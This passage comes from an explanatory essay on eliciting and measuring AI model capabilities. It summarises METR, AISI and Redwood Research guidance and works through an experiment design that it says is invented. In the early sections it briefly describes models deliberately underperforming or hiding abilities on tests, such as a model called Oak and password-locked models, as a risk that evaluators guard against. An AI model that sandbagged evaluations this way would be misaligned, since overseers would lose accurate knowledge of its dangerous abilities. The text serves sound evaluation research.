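Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities face this problem constantly, and a developer may release a model because it scored low. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models, published guidelines on how much elicitation such a test needs. It recommends that evaluators at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason step by step, and give it the best available supporting software. Evaluators then study the model's failures on practice tasks before running the real test.

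METR sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal, a formatting error, or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have a simple remedy that would work on almost any task. Evaluators must fix these even if they first appear in the real test, or else count the attempt as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious remedy. Evaluators should try to fix them on the practice tasks but may count any that remain as failures. Other failures involve trade-offs, where a remedy for one task would cause trouble on another, as some of the prompt edits above seemed to do.

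The guidelines count a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if adding a few generally useful facts to every prompt would fix it, and as real if each task needs its own fact. By this standard, a model that fails because nobody told it that a "protest" needs three participants has not shown inability, since one sentence in every prompt would fix the error, but a model that doesn't know what "the miller" means in one village, and needs a different local fact for each of the other remarks, has a real limitation.

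Before evaluators rely on a low score, METR wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. METR also suggests checking the procedure on a model with a password-locked ability. Its *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, and warns that the score could still be too low, or too high if evaluators excuse real failures as spurious. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

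The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has similar aims. It asks researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the training data, fix obvious failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. It cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power. Neither organisation says how many prompts or labels are enough to make a low score conclusive.

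A low score after fine-tuning is an upper bound on a model's ability only if the training could have exposed that ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out three conditions an evaluator has to argue for. A model that underperforms on the test must also be likely to underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise this underperformance, and the penalty must remove it. Training on human demonstrations can fail to remove it if the model's best strategy is one that people would not use.

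Redwood Research also points out that fine-tuning may teach the ability if the training tasks closely resemble the test, but if they are very different, a model could hide an ability only on the test, as Oak did on its one set of puzzles. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the same kind of task as the test, accepting some risk of overestimating a model to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

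Even good elicitation cannot give a useful upper bound if the tasks are too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval reaching 60, because the model could do nearly every task in the collection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes the collection as nearly saturated, and models have improved since. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company more promising for judging the risks of misalignment than a single assessment when a model is released.

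### From judgement tasks to capability evaluations

The lessons about single prompts, formatting errors and separate test sets apply to both judgement tasks and capability evaluations, but their purposes differ. Someone who evaluates a model for dangerous abilities mainly wants to know what people could get it to do. If one demonstration is enough to make the model capable, the danger may be much the same whether the demonstration revealed the ability or taught it. A researcher who wants to know why a theory prompt did not help has to find out which of the two happened.

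Fine-tuning also has a clearer target in programming, where code either runs or fails, than in judgement tasks, where the target is a set of human labels. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 labels from one panel of readers may learn that panel's habits, which would raise its score even if it understood focalization no better than before.

Current models may have more unused ability on judgement tasks than on mathematics or programming. A comment on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests that reinforcement learning has already brought out much of what models can easily do on the kinds of tasks it trains on, while messier tasks with answers that are hard to check may lag behind. As a rough upper bound, the comment proposes assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at the messy tasks as at the others. That assumption is cautious for judging danger,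 but it gives a poor estimate for a labelling task, because a model that programs well may still not know what "the miller" means, and its skill won't make readers agree about a paragraph that divides them.

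## How to design a test that tells the explanations apart

A researcher can combine control prompts, fine-tuning and a probe in one experiment. Suppose the task is to judge whether a decision is paternalistic. Moral philosophers commonly define paternalism as interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. By this definition, an employer who removes the office coffee machine without asking the staff is being paternalistic if the aim is to help them sleep better, but not if the aim is to save money. Many people use the word more loosely, and would also apply it to a manager who explains a simple form to an experienced colleague in a patronising tone.

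The researcher has 4,000 short descriptions of decisions. Three trained readers label each one "yes" or "no", and the majority decides. The researcher keeps 3,200 descriptions for the final test and uses the other 800 to try out prompts, worked examples and training. This example and all its results are invented.

### Eight conditions

| Condition | What the model receives | Why the researcher includes it |
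|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The task and the two permitted answers | Baseline |
| Irrelevant text | A definition of personal identity, as long as the source definition | Length and scholarly tone |
| Theory name | "Use the definition of paternalism from moral philosophy" | The cue without the content |
| Own explanation | A definition that the model wrote without seeing the source or any labels | What the model already knows |
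| Source definition | The definition that the readers used | The correct content |
| Definition and examples | The source definition and 16 labelled descriptions | How the readers applied it |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 64 labelled descriptions, then the plain prompt | Whether a few labels are enough |
| Probe | The plain prompt, with a classifier trained on the activations for 500 labelled descriptions | Whether the label is readable inside the model |

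The added text should be in the same place in every prompt. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) found that adding a transcript after a question about a video lowered accuracy by 10 points on one dataset, while putting the same transcript before the question did not lower it. The researcher should also save every prompt exactly as the model received it. Lin's first results seemed to show a gain of 4.7 points from choosing better video frames and adding transcripts, but the software had added no transcript on two of the three datasets.

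### Five further checks

The first check is a quiz of 100 questions about the definition, such as whether a rule that protects only other people can be paternalistic. The model answers the questions once without the source definition and once with it. This shows whether the model lacks knowledge of the theory or has that knowledge but misapplies it.

For a human benchmark, a fourth trained reader labels 500 of the test descriptions and agrees with the majority on 87% of them. A model that scores 86% has little room to improve, although 87% is not a strict ceiling because a model can beat a single reader.

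A fifth person labels the same 500 descriptions using only the written definition, without the readers' training or discussions. If this person agrees with the majority on 85%, the definition fits the labels well. If they agree on only 70%, the labels probably depend on something the definition leaves out, so no model should do well by following the definition.

The researcher also writes 200 contrast pairs, each made of two nearly identical descriptions with opposite labels, such as the two employers who remove the coffee machine for different reasons. A model that reacts only to the general topic will give both descriptions the same answer, so the researcher measures the share of pairs in which the model gets both right.

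Finally, the researcher counts unreadable answers in every condition. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, describes a scoring rule for arithmetic problems that rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. The rule rejected 617 of a model's 1,000 answers. A more flexible rule raised the reported accuracy on the same output from 23.2% to 56.6%. A count like this might have explained the F1 of 0.00 that Pichler and Pagel reported for two models with the theory prompt.

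### How many texts the test needs

Both prompts receive the same descriptions, so only the descriptions that exactly one prompt gets right can show which prompt is better. A description scores +1 if only the theory prompt is right, −1 if only the plain prompt is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, g. If d is the share of descriptions that score +1 or −1, the variance of the scores is d − g². This is close to d when the gain is small, so with n descriptions the standard error of the gain is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

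A gain is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of observing that, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total:

$$g = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{7.84\,d}{g^2}$$

If d is 0.15, detecting a gain of three points takes 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 1,300 descriptions. With only 60 texts, as in Pichler and Pagel's smallest tests, the experiment would reliably detect only gains of about 14 points. For a gain that large, the theory prompt would have to be right on nearly all of the roughly nine texts where only one prompt is right.

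The researcher can estimate d from a pilot study on some of the 800 spare descriptions. A value of 0.15 is realistic. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, 16% of the answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong when contract definitions were added, and 22% did when the model's own explanations were added. The table gives the approximate number of texts needed for other values of d. Its last column is for the equivalence test explained below.

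| d | To detect a 2-point gain | To detect a 3-point gain | To detect a 5-point gain | To show equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 980 | 440 | 160 | 1,070 |
| 0.15 | 2,940 | 1,310 | 470 | 3,210 |
| 0.25 | 4,900 | 2,180 | 780 | 5,350 |

The formula is standard for paired data, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed how power depends on the same three quantities when researchers compare language-processing systems. But common tools make it easy to get the wrong number of items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) gives an example of a comparison that needed 1,028 items. A user who applied a textbook adjustment for paired data would have got 515 from three of five common formulas and programs.

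A small sample can show an effect in the wrong direction. Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from a full set of 900, on which the measured effect was small. In 35.8% of the draws, the effect had the opposite sign.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

With 200 descriptions and d = 0.15, a test would miss a true three-point gain about 81% of the time. If the theory had no effect, the result would be non-significant 95% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with no effect as with a three-point gain, which makes it very weak evidence against the gain. With 3,200 descriptions, the test would miss such a gain less than 1% of the time, so a non-significant result would be strong evidence against it.

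Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter.

The researcher first chooses a margin, m, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Here, m is two points. The test passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between −2 and +2, which means the data rule out both a gain and a loss of more than two points.

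That interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If there is no true difference, the estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors:

$$n = \frac{8.56\,d}{m^2} = \frac{8.56 \times 0.15}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

This is why the researcher kept 3,200 descriptions for the test. A four-point margin would need only about 800. The test needs more descriptions if the theory has a small true effect, because the estimate is then closer to one edge of the margin.

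Singh's tables give smaller sample sizes for the same kind of test. With d = 0.15, Singh's formula gives about 2,300 items instead of 3,200. The formula accounts for the estimate differing from zero in only one direction, although it can differ in either, so the real power is about 60%, not the stated 80%.

The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 claims that compressing a model to save memory had left its quality essentially unchanged, and none came with a margin set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from its own data, so it uses them only to rule out larger effects. One of these margins was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper describes as inconclusive.

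A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still passed the equivalence test. That margin would be far too wide for the paternalism test, since many useful theory prompts raise accuracy by less than 10 points. If a result shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, the researcher should report that the experiment was inconclusive.

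Even when the gain is negligible, the researcher should report how many answers changed from wrong to right with the theory and how many changed from right to wrong. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

### Repeated runs, several models and many prompts

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging each description's scores over repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of these 3,200 descriptions, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

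Running the plain prompt twice shows how much repetition would help. Suppose the two runs differ in correctness on 8% of the descriptions. If the theory prompt is equally noisy, 0.08 of the variance of 0.15 comes from the model's changing answers and 0.07 from real differences in how the prompts affect each description. With four runs of each prompt, the variance falls to 0.07 + 0.08/4 = 0.09, so detecting a three-point gain takes about 780 descriptions instead of 1,300. The researcher pays for more model calls but needs fewer human labels. Using a different wording in each run would also make the result depend less on any one phrasing.

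Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that this can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that averaging can't. At temperature zero, a model that leans only slightly towards "yes" on a description would answer "yes" every time. For a yes-or-no task without a chain of thought, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct answer, if the researcher has access to it.

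Testing several models shows whether a finding holds beyond one model, but testing four models on 800 texts does not provide as much evidence as testing on 3,200 different texts, because models tend to find the same texts hard. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%. The researcher should therefore analyse each model separately.

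Texts can also resemble each other. If the 3,200 descriptions came from 400 news articles, eight from each, and the prompts' effects had a correlation of 0.05 within an article, the sample would be worth only about 2,400 independent descriptions. The loss can be much larger. Kotawala found that comparing two models on a broad exam seemed to take 432 questions, but took 13,621 after accounting for the gap between the models being concentrated in certain subjects.

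When a researcher tests many prompts, some will seem to help by chance. Here the researcher plans six comparisons: each of the other five prompts against the plain prompt, and the source definition against the model's own explanation. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by six, which raises the number of texts needed to detect a three-point gain from about 1,300 to 2,000. Kotawala calculates that a study with 40 comparisons needs 2.1 times as many items as a study with one. The researcher can limit this increase by choosing among wordings on the 800 spare descriptions, and by writing down the comparisons, margin and scoring rule before the final test. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance.

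### Texts that the model has seen in training

A model that has memorized the test labels will score well with any prompt, so its results will look just like those of a model that already uses the theory. Partial memorization also makes real gains look smaller. If a model has memorized the labels for 40% of the descriptions, a five-point gain on the rest will appear as a three-point gain overall.

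The safest remedy is to write new texts and keep their labels private. If the researcher has to use existing texts, about half should date from after the model's training data ends. A much higher score on the older half suggests that the model remembers those texts, but the newer ones may be harder, so the human benchmark should cover both halves. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem if its 64 descriptions include near-copies of test items.

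### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for three open models. Except for the quiz and the contrast pairs, the figures are percent accuracy on the 3,200 test descriptions. Fewer than 1% of the answers were unreadable in any condition. The person who had only the written definition agreed with the labels on 85% of descriptions.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
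| Plain prompt | 85.4 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Irrelevant text | 85.0 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| Theory name | 85.6 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Own explanation | 85.5 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Source definition | 85.9 | 83.0 | 74.7 |
| Definition and examples | 86.3 | 84.6 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| Probe | 85.0 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| Quiz, without and with the definition | 95, 97 | 55, 94 | 95, 96 |
| Contrast pairs, both right (plain prompt) | 91 | 48 | 50 |

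For model A, the source definition added 0.5 points. If d is 0.15, the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6, so the effect is equivalent to zero within the two-point margin. The model was already close to the human benchmark of 87% and got both descriptions right in 91% of the contrast pairs. The best explanation is that it already used the definition, or something very close to it.

Model B's accuracy rose 8.9 points when the prompt included the source definition, but did not rise when it included the model's own explanation. Its quiz score rose from 55 to 94 with the definition in the prompt, so it lacked knowledge that the definition supplied. If its own explanation had raised accuracy to 82%, the limit would have been elicitation.

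Model C gained as little from the definition as model A did, but unlike model A, it has an application failure. It could answer questions about the definition, yet it scored 13 points below the human benchmark and failed half of the contrast pairs. A person could reproduce most of the labels from the text of the definition alone, so the definition fits the labels well.

Fine-tuning on 64 labels raised model C's accuracy to 83.1%, so the model can do the task after training. The labels may have taught it the rule rather than brought out an ability it already had, since model B, which did not know the definition, did almost as well after training on the same labels. The probe can't rule this out either, because it learned from 500 labels.

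The average gain from the source definition across the three models was about three points, but that average isn't representative of any of them. The next table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Still ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| The model already uses the theory | Near the human benchmark with every prompt; high quiz score; most contrast pairs right | **Yes, without the contrast pairs:** a shortcut or remembered labels would look the same |
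| Missing knowledge | The source definition helps but the model's own explanation does not; the quiz score is low until the prompt includes the definition | **Partly:** the model may have written a poor explanation of something it knows |
| Elicitation bottleneck | The theory name or the model's own explanation helps about as much as the source definition; irrelevant text does not help | **Mostly clear** |
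| Application failure | High quiz score, but the source definition does not help; a person can reproduce the labels from it | **Yes:** a better prompt might still get the model to apply the definition |
| The theory does not fit the labels | The definition changes many answers without raising accuracy; a person using only the definition also misses many labels; examples or fine-tuning help | **Partly:** the theory may fit, but the written definition may be too vague |
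| Ability beyond reach | No prompt or fine-tuning helps, although trained readers agree well | **Yes:** the training may have been too weak or the labels too few |

To test whether an ability is beyond a model's reach, the researcher can fine-tune the model on more labels. If accuracy is still flat after several thousand labels, it becomes much more plausible that the ability is out of reach for that model and training method. If accuracy rises only with that many labels, the model probably learned the task from them.

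Several explanations can be true of one model at once. The researcher can check for this by sorting the errors by the three parts of the definition. A model might recognise interference and judge motives well, but assume people consented whenever a description mentions no objection. In that case, adding a sentence about consent to the prompt might help more than adding a page of theory.

Researchers cannot fine-tune many commercial models or access their activations. They can still run the six prompts, the quiz and the contrast pairs on those models. These tests can identify missing knowledge and most elicitation bottlenecks, but they cannot show whether training could fix an application failure or the task is beyond the model's ability.
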